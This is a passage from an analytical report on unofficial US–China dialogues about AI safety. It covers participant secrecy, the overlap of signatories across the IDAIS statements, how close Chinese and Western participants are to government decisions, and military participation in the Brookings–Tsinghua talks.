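If a dialogue has more than one session, its organisers must decide how many people to invite back. Suppose 30 people attend the first session and everyone meets everyone else, which creates 435 pairs. If all 30 return, the second session creates no new pairs. If 20 return with 10 newcomers, it creates 245 new pairs and renews 190. Guest and colleagues see value in both new contacts and stronger relationships, and leave the balance to the organiser.

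Brookings (2025) describes "consistent teams" that kept meeting through two American administrations. Early on, the two sides found they lacked shared definitions, so they worked together on a glossary of AI terms. This is slow work that suits people who already know each other. But Burgess and Burgess warn that when several organisers recruit the same local people, those people burn out after saying the same things to one another without seeing any change.

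### Confidential guest lists

Guest and colleagues recommend a rule that lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They are less certain about hiding the participant list from the public. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending and stops one controversial participant from harming the others' reputations, but it also denies participants public credit and may mean that fewer people notice a published summary. As a compromise, they suggest naming only the people for whom publicity does more good than harm, and announcing that the list is incomplete.

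Organisers vary in how much they disclose. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations keeps its discussions off the record but publishes its delegation lists. The Singapore Conference on AI posted a list of participants online that includes OpenAI's head of safety systems (SCAI, 2025). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023 without a public announcement, although governments knew of the talks.

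A partial list of participants can make a group look further from power than it is, because people with sensitive government posts often have the most to lose from publicity and may be left off. An organiser can also make a group look closer to power than it is by claiming that unnamed senior figures attended, which outsiders cannot check. Claim B, about access, is therefore hard to settle from public lists alone.

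### People who decline

Organisers don't fully control who takes part. Burgess and Burgess observe that people who are content with the status quo, or who see no hope of changing it, won't want to take part, and that those who attend under pressure are likely to undermine the process. In a US–China dialogue on AI, this would exclude people who think the danger is trivial and people who fear it but are sure the other side would cheat. The second group matters because they share the scientists' worry but reject their remedy.

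Some people refuse for reasons other than their opinions. Governments can withhold passports or visas, and employers may object. Guest and colleagues also warn that contact with a rival country can damage a participant's career, a risk that may matter more to someone with a security clearance than to a tenured professor.

Outsiders can infer little from a company's absence from the Geneva meetings. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, and DailyAI adds that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. Each company may have disagreed with the purpose, worried about secrets or had no invitation. Organisers could clear up some of this without exposing anyone by publishing how many people they invited and how many declined, by country and profession.

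## The same names on successive statements

Guest lists are often secret, but signatures are public, so anyone can count how often the same people sign. That overlap affects how much weight a series of statements deserves. If the same thirty Chinese and Western scientists wrote four warnings in two years, the warnings would be closer to one repeated finding than to four separate ones.

### Who signed which text

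The table covers seven prominent signers and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. It includes the first four statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), based on IDAIS's own lists of signatories, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has contributors instead of signers.

| Person | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Singapore 2026 |
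|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stuart Russell | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Andrew Yao | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | yes | yes | sources differ | yes | yes |
| Xue Lan | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zeng Yi | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gillian Hadfield | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

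The Ditchley names match those that Russell's research centre, CHAI, published at the time in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The Venice names are less certain. The organisers' list omits Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, but a page of profiles from IDAIS marks both as signatories. Zhang most likely signed, since he also helped convene that session, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. But at least one entry in the profiles is doubtful, because they list Conor McGurk as a Ditchley signatory and CHAI's list doesn't include him. The counts below therefore follow the organisers' lists.

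Most of the seven have signed or co-written other texts as well. Bengio is the first signatory of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter of March 2023. He and Hinton are the first two signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng signed both, as MIRI noted. Yao and Zeng also appear on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which concerns AI and the life sciences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes Russell, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng among its authors. All four founders of IDAIS signed its London statement in 2026.

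### Two measures of overlap

Two simple measures of how similar two lists are can give quite different impressions. The Jaccard overlap is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The share repeated is the number of people on both lists divided by the length of the second list.

If a first list has 24 names and a second has 20, with 12 people on both, the two lists contain 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different people. The Jaccard overlap is only 12/32, or 0.375, but 12 of the 20 people on the second list, or 60%, had already signed the first.

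The Beijing and Venice lists have 24 and 31 names, with 15 people on both:

- Jaccard overlap: 15 / (24 + 31 − 15) = 15/40 = 0.375
- Share repeated: 15/31 ≈ 48%

The Jaccard overlap is the same as in the invented example, but the share repeated is lower because the Venice list is longer. If Ya-Qin Zhang and Song did sign in Venice, the overlap rises to 17/40, or 0.425, and the share repeated rises to 17/33, or 52%. Two disputed names are enough to move the share from just under half to just over half, so the exact percentages are not reliable.

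Venice and Shanghai have 18 people in common:

- Jaccard overlap: 18 / (31 + 32 − 18) = 18/45 = 0.40
- Share repeated: 18/32 ≈ 56%

| Session | Names | New to the series | Also on the previous list | Jaccard overlap with the previous list | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley 2023 | 19 | 19 | – | – | – |
| Beijing 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 11/32 ≈ 0.34 | 46% |
| Venice 2024 | 31 | 15 | 15 | 15/40 ≈ 0.38 | 48% |
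| Shanghai 2025 | 32 | 11 | 18 | 18/45 = 0.40 | 56% |

Some people miss a session and then return, which is why the new and repeated names don't always add up to the total.

These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce. The Beijing and Venice statements share fifteen names. Lists of 24 and 31 people drawn at random from the imaginary field of 1,000 experts used earlier would share less than one name on average (24 × 31 / 1,000).

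Part of the rise in repeat signatories comes from the organisers' staff, so the group may be closing to newcomers less than the table suggests. Two people from the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI signed in Beijing, five in Venice and four in Shanghai. Without them, the share of signatories who had also signed the previous statement was 41% in Beijing and 50% in both Venice and Shanghai.

### A core of regulars and a changing edge

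The four lists carry 106 signatures from 58 people. Thirty people signed only once, while fourteen signed three or four times and supplied 48 of the signatures, or 45%. Six people are on all four lists: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. If Ya-Qin Zhang signed in Venice, he is the seventh.

Ten of the fourteen regulars are academics, and none lists a current post at a commercial AI company. People from the companies mostly sign once, though Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman signed in both Venice and Shanghai, and Tian Tian, who runs the Chinese company RealAI, also signed twice. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed only in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist only in Venice, and the StepFun co-founder only in Shanghai. Counting every company that has appeared on an IDAIS list would therefore exaggerate the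 series' ties to industry.

Meetings in China also seem to bring in more new Chinese signers than meetings in Europe. Of the 58 people, 25 belong to organisations in mainland China, counting the governance expert Fu Ying, whose entry gives no post. They made up 9 of the 13 newcomers in Beijing and 8 of the 11 in Shanghai, but only 4 of the 15 in Venice. The hosts' own staff may explain part of the difference, since two of the eight in Shanghai worked at the meeting's partner institutes.

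### What a count of names misses

Both measures count anyone who has not signed before as a newcomer. Zhipu's chief scientist is therefore a newcomer in Venice, although the company's chief executive had signed six months earlier. Dan Hendrycks is a newcomer in Shanghai, but he runs the Center for AI Safety, which had collected Hinton's and Bengio's signatures two years before. Max Tegmark, who signed at Ditchley and in Shanghai, heads the Future of Life Institute. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that in October 2025 the institute published its own statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Some of the people who organise the open letters also attend the dialogues, and a comparison of two lists can easily miss this overlap.

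A missing name is also hard to interpret. Zeng isn't on the Shanghai list, but he helped write the 2026 international report, which suggests he hadn't lost interest in the subject. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent guest at the Shanghai session but isn't on the list either. He may have disagreed with the text, his position may have made signing awkward, or he may not sign such statements.

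Signing a statement doesn't prove that someone attended in person. Hinton took part in the Venice session remotely, according to a news report reposted by Portside. Press coverage also doesn't always make clear how many people signed. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reported that Hinton signed the Shanghai statement with "over 20" others, while the organisers' list has 31 others. Either the report was imprecise or some people added their names afterwards.

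### How repetition changes the evidence

The first four IDAIS statements carry 106 signatures from 58 people, so they aren't four independent confirmations. Even 58 overstates the number of independent endorsements, because many of the signatories worked on the same drafts. A core member's fourth signature mainly shows that this person hasn't changed their mind.

Supporters sometimes claim more agreement than the signatures show. In September 2025 campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on limits that AI must not cross. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, said it represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* page lists people from more professions than IDAIS does,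 including a former assistant secretary-general of the United Nations, a member of the Swedish parliament and the head of cybersecurity research at the bank Santander. But the list leaves out anyone who declined to sign, so one Swedish legislator's signature is not evidence of what the Swedish parliament thinks.

Sceptics can also overreach by treating the repeated names as evidence that the signers are wrong. If a doctor signs ten letters about smoking, the tenth is as accurate as the first.

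Repeated names don't show that few people support the statements, either. A meeting of thirty people produces a list of about thirty names whether the field contains fifty sympathisers or five thousand. A high overlap may also reflect an organiser's wish to invite people back more than a shortage of willing guests.

The China Focus prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) treats the recurring names as an asset. It argues that dense personal networks sustained US–China research cooperation while cooperation between the governments broke down. If one channel closes, people who already know each other can find another. Its example is Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, whose former associates include Heide and Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing. This is a good argument for the durability of the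 dialogues, but it fits poorly with any claim that their statements come from separate groups of experts, because the same network also ties the signers to one another.

### Has the circle widened?

New people have signed, though often to statements with milder demands. In May 2023 heads of AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called for extinction risk from AI to be a global priority but did not specify what anyone should do about it. Its organisers wanted to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who take severe risks seriously. For that purpose a short text with many signers is better than a detailed one with few. The later call to ban superintelligence would require much more of a company, so a chief executive could refuse to sign it after signing the 2023 statement in good conscience.

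The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the best test, because its contributor pages give names and employers. They name 120 different people, including the writers and the secretariat. Fourteen of them had signed the Shanghai statement:

- Jaccard overlap: 14 / (32 + 120 − 14) = 14/138 ≈ 0.10
- Share repeated: 14/120 ≈ 12%

By either measure, this is mostly a new group. But the same 14 people make up 44% of the Shanghai signers, and 8 of the 14 steering committee members had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. Earlier signers are a small minority of the contributors but a majority of the steering committee, so "the same names again" and "more than a hundred contributors" are both fair descriptions.

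The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The document's scope probably made it easier for them to take part. The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls it a consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document". An engineer can agree that open-weight models need better safeguards without asking for any limit on what their company builds.

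Of the 120 people, 22 work for organisations in mainland China, and 14 of those hadn't signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. Ten of the 14 come from organisations that already had a signer, including five from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and three from Concordia AI. The other four come from Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei and Zhejiang University, none of which had an earlier IDAIS signer. This small widening matters for claim B, about access, because three of the four organisations are large technology firms.

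In America, employees of AI companies have begun to issue warnings of their own, as in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic were co-authors of a joint paper. Such people are harder to dismiss as outsiders. However, the participation of two senior figures at American companies doesn't show that anyone in Beijing or Shenzhen has changed position.

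More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed a letter in their own names on defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks, DW reported. They expect such attacks to become far more widespread within months, which is close to what the scientists forecast in London. The two groups agree on the danger, but much less on who should bear the burden of reducing it. The companies want more money and better tools for defence, whereas the London signers wanted testing before release and, where necessary, delay.

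In October 2026, a larger group of scientists, from 34 countries, made a more demanding proposal. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they asked for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They also wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Even if all 58 people from the first four IDAIS lists had signed, about 340 of the 400 names would be new to that series. This is strong evidence that more than a few dozen scientists hold such views.

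It is weaker evidence of a change in who leads. The best-known signers were again Hinton and Bengio, and Karadeglija (2026) also names Hadfield in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign, and has argued that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures. Neither news report gives the number of Chinese signers or names any. The signers come from 34 countries, but that total doesn't show whether any are Chinese, and for a dialogue meant to connect Beijing and Washington, the number of Chinese signers matters more than the number of countries.

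## How close participants are to state decisions

Claim B is that the signers mostly don't influence governments. Testing it requires checking each signer's career, because a count of signatures can't show influence. We also have to define "close to power" first, since nearly every eminent scientist has some tie to a state.

### Six kinds of closeness

A participant may hold a government office, sit on an advisory committee, brief officials, run an institution that the state funds, write rules that a government adopts, or know a decision-maker personally. Public evidence is much better for some of these connections than for others.

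| Kind of closeness | What public evidence can establish | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Formal office | The post, its dates and its legal powers | Whether the holder controls the AI decision at issue |
| Advisory appointment | Membership of a committee and its published advice | Whether officials followed the advice |
| Documented briefing | That a meeting took place, and sometimes its subject | What the officials took from it |
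| Control of a state-funded institution | Who runs it and what it publishes | Whether ministries use its work |
| Authorship of adopted rules | Named drafters, or wording from someone's earlier work | Who put the wording in, and why |
| Personal access | Letters, photographs and participants' own accounts | How often they talk, and about what |

Only a formal office gives the authority to issue or block a decision on AI policy. Other roles give people a chance to advise, and a scientist can advise a ministry for twenty years without having that authority.

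Authorship of an adopted rule is the best evidence of influence, because the other items in the table show only an opportunity to influence decisions. But governments seldom name their drafters, and two texts may have similar wording because both drew on a third. Personal access might matter more than any other item, though it leaves so few traces that a lack of evidence for it proves little.

Briefings of top leaders are also mostly private, but state media name the outside lecturers at study sessions of China's Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership. The April 2025 session was only the second on AI, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture, which is the best-documented briefing of top leaders. He had not signed the Ditchley, Beijing or Venice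 statements, though some of the signers may brief the same leaders privately.

Titles are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence, partly because they go out of date. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, describes Zeng Yi as a serving member of the United Nations advisory body on AI, although that body delivered its final report in September 2024. Other titles sound more important than the job is. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan are leading figures in China's AI safety association, which launched in February 2025 (MIRI incorrectly says June). Singer and colleagues found that, four months after the launch, the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. A missing title can also mislead. Fu Ying's IDAIS entry gives no post, but she was once a vice foreign minister.

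Common ties also deserve less weight than rare ones. Tsinghua is a public university, and Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, so a Tsinghua professorship is a tie to the state. But thousands of people have that tie, so it is weak evidence that any one of them is close to state decisions. A personal letter from President Xi Jinping is stronger evidence, because few professors receive one.

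### Where China makes decisions about AI

In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start official talks on AI. Soon afterwards Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, mapped the Chinese bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* to work out which officials Americans should try to meet. He calls parts of his map informed speculation because turf wars in Beijing are hard to see from outside.

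Five bodies do most of the work:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces the binding rules, including compulsory registration and testing of models before release.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy between ministries. The leadership gave it this role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises leaders on where the science is going and funds large projects.
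- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with industrial uses of AI and much of the technical work behind the regulations.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles diplomacy, with its arms control department coordinating AI matters.

Communist Party commissions sit above them and give political direction and approval, but rarely draft rules. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration. Ding Xuexiang, another member of the Politburo's standing committee, chairs the one for science and technology. Someone who wants to change a Chinese AI rule therefore needs to be heard by the officials who draft it and, for anything controversial, by the party leaders who approve it.

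Sheehan found throughout that the people best placed to engage with Americans often have little real power, while those with power often have neither the experience nor the inclination to engage abroad. His clearest example is the Cyberspace Administration, which is close to the top leadership but, as far as he knows, has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

His claim is only that this is "often" true, and there are exceptions. He Lifeng, a vice-premier and Politburo member who used to run the planning commission, regularly negotiates with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. Sheehan thought him the most logical counterpart for Bessent on AI, and the two men did lead talks in New York on 20 September 2026 that covered AI, trade and investment, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Global Times' *China,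 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Economic officials were in charge, and neither account names a scientist, though technical staff may have attended.

The gap between knowledge and power extends beyond unofficial dialogues. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" inside both governments. The US government's best testers of advanced models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, but their agreements with the companies are voluntary and they can't stop a release. Critics who compare dialogue participants with officials who both understand and control the models are using a standard that almost nobody in either government meets.

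### Five Chinese participants

**Xue Lan** has the strongest public record of advising the Chinese state on AI. He chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which in 2021 published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. It is unclear whether he still chairs the committee. Singer and colleagues described the role in the past tense in 2025, but Asia Society still listed him as chair in 2026. Singer and colleagues also call him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, but give no example of his advice.

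Of the five, Xue came closest to writing adopted rules, through the 2021 norms. The norms weren't binding, and nobody outside the committee knows which sentences Xue wrote. Still, Sheehan reports that some principles from the ministry's expert committees influenced the language of later official documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 statement of its aims for international rules.

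Xue also led the drafting of a July 2024 paper from several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later the scientists in Venice, including Xue, built their statement around the same phrase. They may have taken it from his paper or from the wider literature on public goods. If it came from his paper, an idea spread from China through the dialogue, whereas Western supporters usually hope ideas will spread to China.

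**Zeng Yi** belonged to the same national committee as of March 2025. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which was founded in February 2025 and is roughly a city-level version of a national safety institute. It appears to test Chinese models, but no published description suggests that it can block one. In 2023 he warned the UN Security Council about the risk of extinction, but that documented briefing was for diplomats, not Chinese leaders.

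Zeng's place on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report is better evidence of official trust, because governments nominated the panel's members. His inclusion in the official talks with Washington would be better evidence still. Asia Society says it will watch for this as a sign of how Beijing intends to approach the talks.

**Fu Ying** is the only one of the five who has held high government office. She was vice foreign minister until 2013, before today's AI systems existed, so she never had authority over them. Since then her role has been to explain, persuade and convene. She led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, and her security studies centre at Tsinghua has run long dialogues with American think tanks. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue.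 Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

**Andrew Yao**, dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, has the most striking sign of personal standing with Xi Jinping. In mid-2024 Chinese state media published a letter in which Xi replied to him and praised his scientific work. At a large Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao said that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. The letter shows that Xi values him as a scientist, but not that Xi has asked him about extinction risk from AI or would change a policy on his advice.

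**Ya-Qin Zhang** has the fewest public ties to the state. His known links are with industry and international science, as he came to Tsinghua from Baidu and was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. He has claimed that governments used IDAIS statements when drawing up "policies and regulations". The Cyberspace Administration issues most of China's binding AI rules, so recognisable IDAIS wording in one of its rules would support his claim.

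Set against the map, the five cluster in one part of the bureaucracy.

| Body | Its power over AI | Public ties of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces binding rules | None in the published profiles |
| Planning commission | Coordinates ministries | Yao and Xue, through the safety association, which Sheehan was told it oversees |
| Science ministry | Advises leaders, funds research | Xue and Zeng, through the expert committee |
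| Industry ministry | Standards and technical support | Indirect, since two of its research bodies belong to the safety association |
| Foreign ministry | Diplomacy | Fu, who used to work there, and Xue, whose institute supports it |
| Party commissions | Direction and approval | None in the published profiles |

Their strongest ties are with the science and foreign ministries, which are the most used to dealing with foreigners but do not write the binding rules. The science ministry has played a smaller part in domestic regulation since a 2023 reorganisation, but the same reform made it the office of the party's science commission, giving its advisers a possible route to Ding Xuexiang. Asia Society argues that the foreign ministry lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the other bodies and depends heavily on outside experts, including the Tsinghua institute where Xue is founding dean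 and Fu is honorary dean.

A standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration recently set up a working group on AI safety and security, which is one place to look for closer ties to the state. Sheehan expects the group to become important in how the Chinese state understands the risks of the most advanced models. Joining it would bring a scientist closer to the setting of binding requirements than another deanship would.

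### Three Western scientists and two former US officials

Yoshua Bengio has the clearest official mandate of the Western scientists, because the British government chose him to lead the International AI Safety Report. He has no authority over how governments respond to it. He teaches in Montreal, and his best-documented government tie is to Britain rather than the United States.

Bengio and Stuart Russell both testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. This is documented access to lawmakers, but senators hear many witnesses, and an invitation to testify doesn't show that anyone took the advice. Russell is a professor at Berkeley and the only one of the three who works in the United States. Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor in Toronto who left Google in 2023 and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. His fame probably gets him a hearing when he wants one, but he holds no post that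 gives him a part in government decisions.

Western scientists don't all deal with the same government. A Canadian professor with a British mandate, for example, can be close to two governments and still far from the White House, which matters most for an agreement with Beijing.

The former US officials were much closer to state decisions. Sarah Beran handled China policy on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy, but that didn't make her responsible for AI. The council's senior director for technology and a State Department envoy led the American side at the Geneva talks in May 2024. Beran and Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, have both left office. They can explain how Washington worked and call people who are still there, but neither can commit the United States to anything.

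How long such contacts last depends on politics. According to Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor the envoy's position survived the change of administration in Washington. Fu Ying, by contrast, presented China's new AI safety association to foreign audiences in 2025, twelve years after leaving the foreign ministry. Because the same party stays in power in China, a retired official can remain useful to it for decades, while a new American administration may distrust everyone who worked for the last one.

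### What insiders and outsiders can carry home

Scholars of Track II talks use "transfer" to mean the movement of an idea or contact from an unofficial dialogue into official policy. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, saw that participants in such talks have to change how they think and then take the new thinking home to people with power. The conditions that help with one can hinder the other.

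A serving official can take an idea straight to a minister, but Burton warned that officials tend to defend a fixed position in the meeting. An independent scholar can think freely, but the minister can ignore the result. Burton and Kelman both favoured people with political influence but no office, such as advisers, members of parliament and retired diplomats. Xue and Fu fit that description well.

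Even people in this middle position face the autonomy dilemma. Herman Kraft, a Philippine political scientist, described it in 2000, drawing on the experience of Southeast Asian security institutes. The institutes had influence because governments trusted them, and they were reluctant to criticise those governments for fear of losing that influence.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a serving official has a 20% chance of accepting a new idea in the meeting and a 50% chance of getting it heard at home. For an independent scientist, the chances are 80% and 5%, and for an adviser who holds no official post, they are 50% and 40%.

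- Official: 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%
- Scientist: 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%
- Adviser: 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%
- Scientist who first persuades the adviser: 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 16%

With these figures, the scientist does four times better by going through the adviser than by approaching the government directly. A critic who sees only a list of professors would miss this route, which depends on whether some of them can pass an idea to someone officials trust. The calculation leaves out the risk that participants who come home with ideas that sound foreign will lose the trust that made them worth inviting. A more successful meeting can therefore reduce their chance of being heard afterwards.

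Ronald Fisher, another scholar of unofficial diplomacy, distinguished what passes into the official process from the route it takes. A new attitude, a single proposal or a whole framework for negotiation might go to leaders, to official negotiators or to the public. In his handbook, which Guest and colleagues drew on, Peter Jones argues that organisers need to plan this transfer. Organisers of a US–China dialogue on AI would have to specify which participant takes the result to which office, which a public statement addressed to "governments" does not do.

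Fu's public writing shows how hard it is to interpret an insider. In a February 2025 article, she urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She then defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, against Bengio's warning that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. This argument suits Chinese companies, which are among the leading developers of such models, but it is also a respectable one that many Western engineers make. A foreign reader can't tell whether Fu was giving her own judgement, protecting a national interest, or both.

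Transfer is just as hard to prove when an official later supports steps like those an insider proposed. On 12 May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre, called a sweeping US–China framework on AI "unrealistic" and recommended narrower steps, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Bessent has since said that the official talks should cover good practice in testing advanced models and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

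This looks like a think tank's idea becoming policy, but there are other explanations. Both proposals were already common among specialists. Xiao might also have known what officials were considering, in which case her article followed policy instead of influencing it. According to Bessent's account in September, the United States proposed the notification mechanism, so advice from Tsinghua to Beijing can't fully explain it. AI Safety China claims only that views like Xiao's, while not government policy, help shape the debate in China.

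### Unequal access on the two sides

In the public record, the Chinese participants have more ties to their own government than the Western scientists have to the US government. This is partly because of China's political system, where, according to Singer and colleagues, academics often serve as a main channel for policy ideas and advise senior party leaders. Claim B is therefore wrong about Xue, Zeng and Fu if access means being able to reach officials, but right about all five participants if it means authority over AI policy. The published profiles also show no tie to the agency that writes the binding rules.

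A ministry can also disagree with participants who are close to it. In September 2026 The Business Times reported that China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to pace AI development for safety as "fear-mongering". The ministry relies on the institute where Xue and Fu hold posts, and both have signed statements about catastrophic risk. But the calls came from the heads of American technology companies, whom Beijing has other reasons to distrust, and the ministry might have responded less harshly to a proposal from Chinese scientists.

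A more serious doubt is whether the Chinese government keeps ties with worried scientists for their advice or because they represent the country well abroad. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed the safety association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, and they describe its members' concern about catastrophe as a minority position in Chinese AI policy. The answer depends on whether officials consult these scientists on domestic rules or mainly send them to conferences. Xue's work on the 2021 norms is evidence of consultation, but the association, whose website existed only in English in 2025, looks more like a way to represent China abroad.

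The two sides' unequal access to government limits what their exchanges can achieve. If Xue and Bengio agreed on a way to test dangerous models, Xue could take it to at least two Chinese ministries through known routes. Bengio could take it to the British government and, through his report, to many others, but he has no comparable route into the American executive branch. According to Asia Society, US officials, including those from the government's own testing centre, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community either.

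In the present talks, closeness to power depends on who advises Bessent and He Lifeng on AI. Public accounts of their meeting in New York don't name those advisers, and a list of academic titles isn't enough to identify them.

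## Military and intelligence participation

Ties to China's civilian ministries don't bring a scientist close to its armed forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, not the government, so the foreign ministry can't easily speak for it, according to CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*. Xi Jinping leads both the Party and the government, but Fu Ying's standing with diplomats doesn't automatically give her the same standing with generals.

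Military and intelligence participants hold very different positions. Serving officers and intelligence officials work under orders and know current secrets. Retired ones know how things worked a few years ago and can no longer give orders. Scholars at military academies fall somewhere in between, since many wear a uniform but do research instead of commanding troops.

Nobody with a military or intelligence background is identifiable from IDAIS's first four lists of signatories, but the lists give current posts and may omit earlier military careers. The security dialogues have closer ties to defence, though not as close as one might expect from their subject.

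### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

This dialogue began in July 2019, when Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at a peace forum. Brookings approached Fu Ying there, and the two teams first met that October. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, gave this account in the Brookings Institution webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said he had feared that two countries building military AI without talking would end up in a war neither wanted.

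The teams had met 11 times by January 2025 and 14 times by June 2026. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the businessman Andrew Forrest set up, funded the meetings, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Berggruen also co-hosted the IDAIS session in Venice, so the two series of dialogues share a backer.

Xiao described a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts and more than 20 Americans, not all of whom attend every round. The American delegation has been led by Colin Kahl, a former civilian official, not a retired officer, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), from the host Tsinghua CISS, wrongly calls him a former deputy secretary. More than 30 members took part in the 13th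 round, held in Dubai in November 2025.

Tucker Hamilton, a former chief of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, has the closest military connection of the named Americans. He co-chaired a session in Munich in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025).

The most detailed public list of Chinese participants is in Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva* (2026), which covers the seven-person CISS delegation that met the Brookings team in Geneva in June 2026, between full rounds. It lists one member with a military-academy background, Zhang Ling, a former associate professor at the PLA's National Defense University. Li Qiang directs an institute of military law, but at a civilian university. The other five work at Tsinghua,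 Peking University and Fudan University.

Zhou Bo, a senior fellow at CISS, was a senior colonel in the PLA in 2020, when he wrote a newspaper article calling for more US–China rules in areas including AI, according to CSIS. He chairs sessions on military AI at CISS's own seminars and may well join its talks with Brookings, though CISS doesn't name him in its account of the February 2025 round.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs the dialogue's war games, was asked in the webinar how the two countries' military uses of AI compare. She replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military.

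### The meeting in Thailand

A second series focuses on weapons. Its members met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an unnamed former senior US official. Both joined the series after leaving government.

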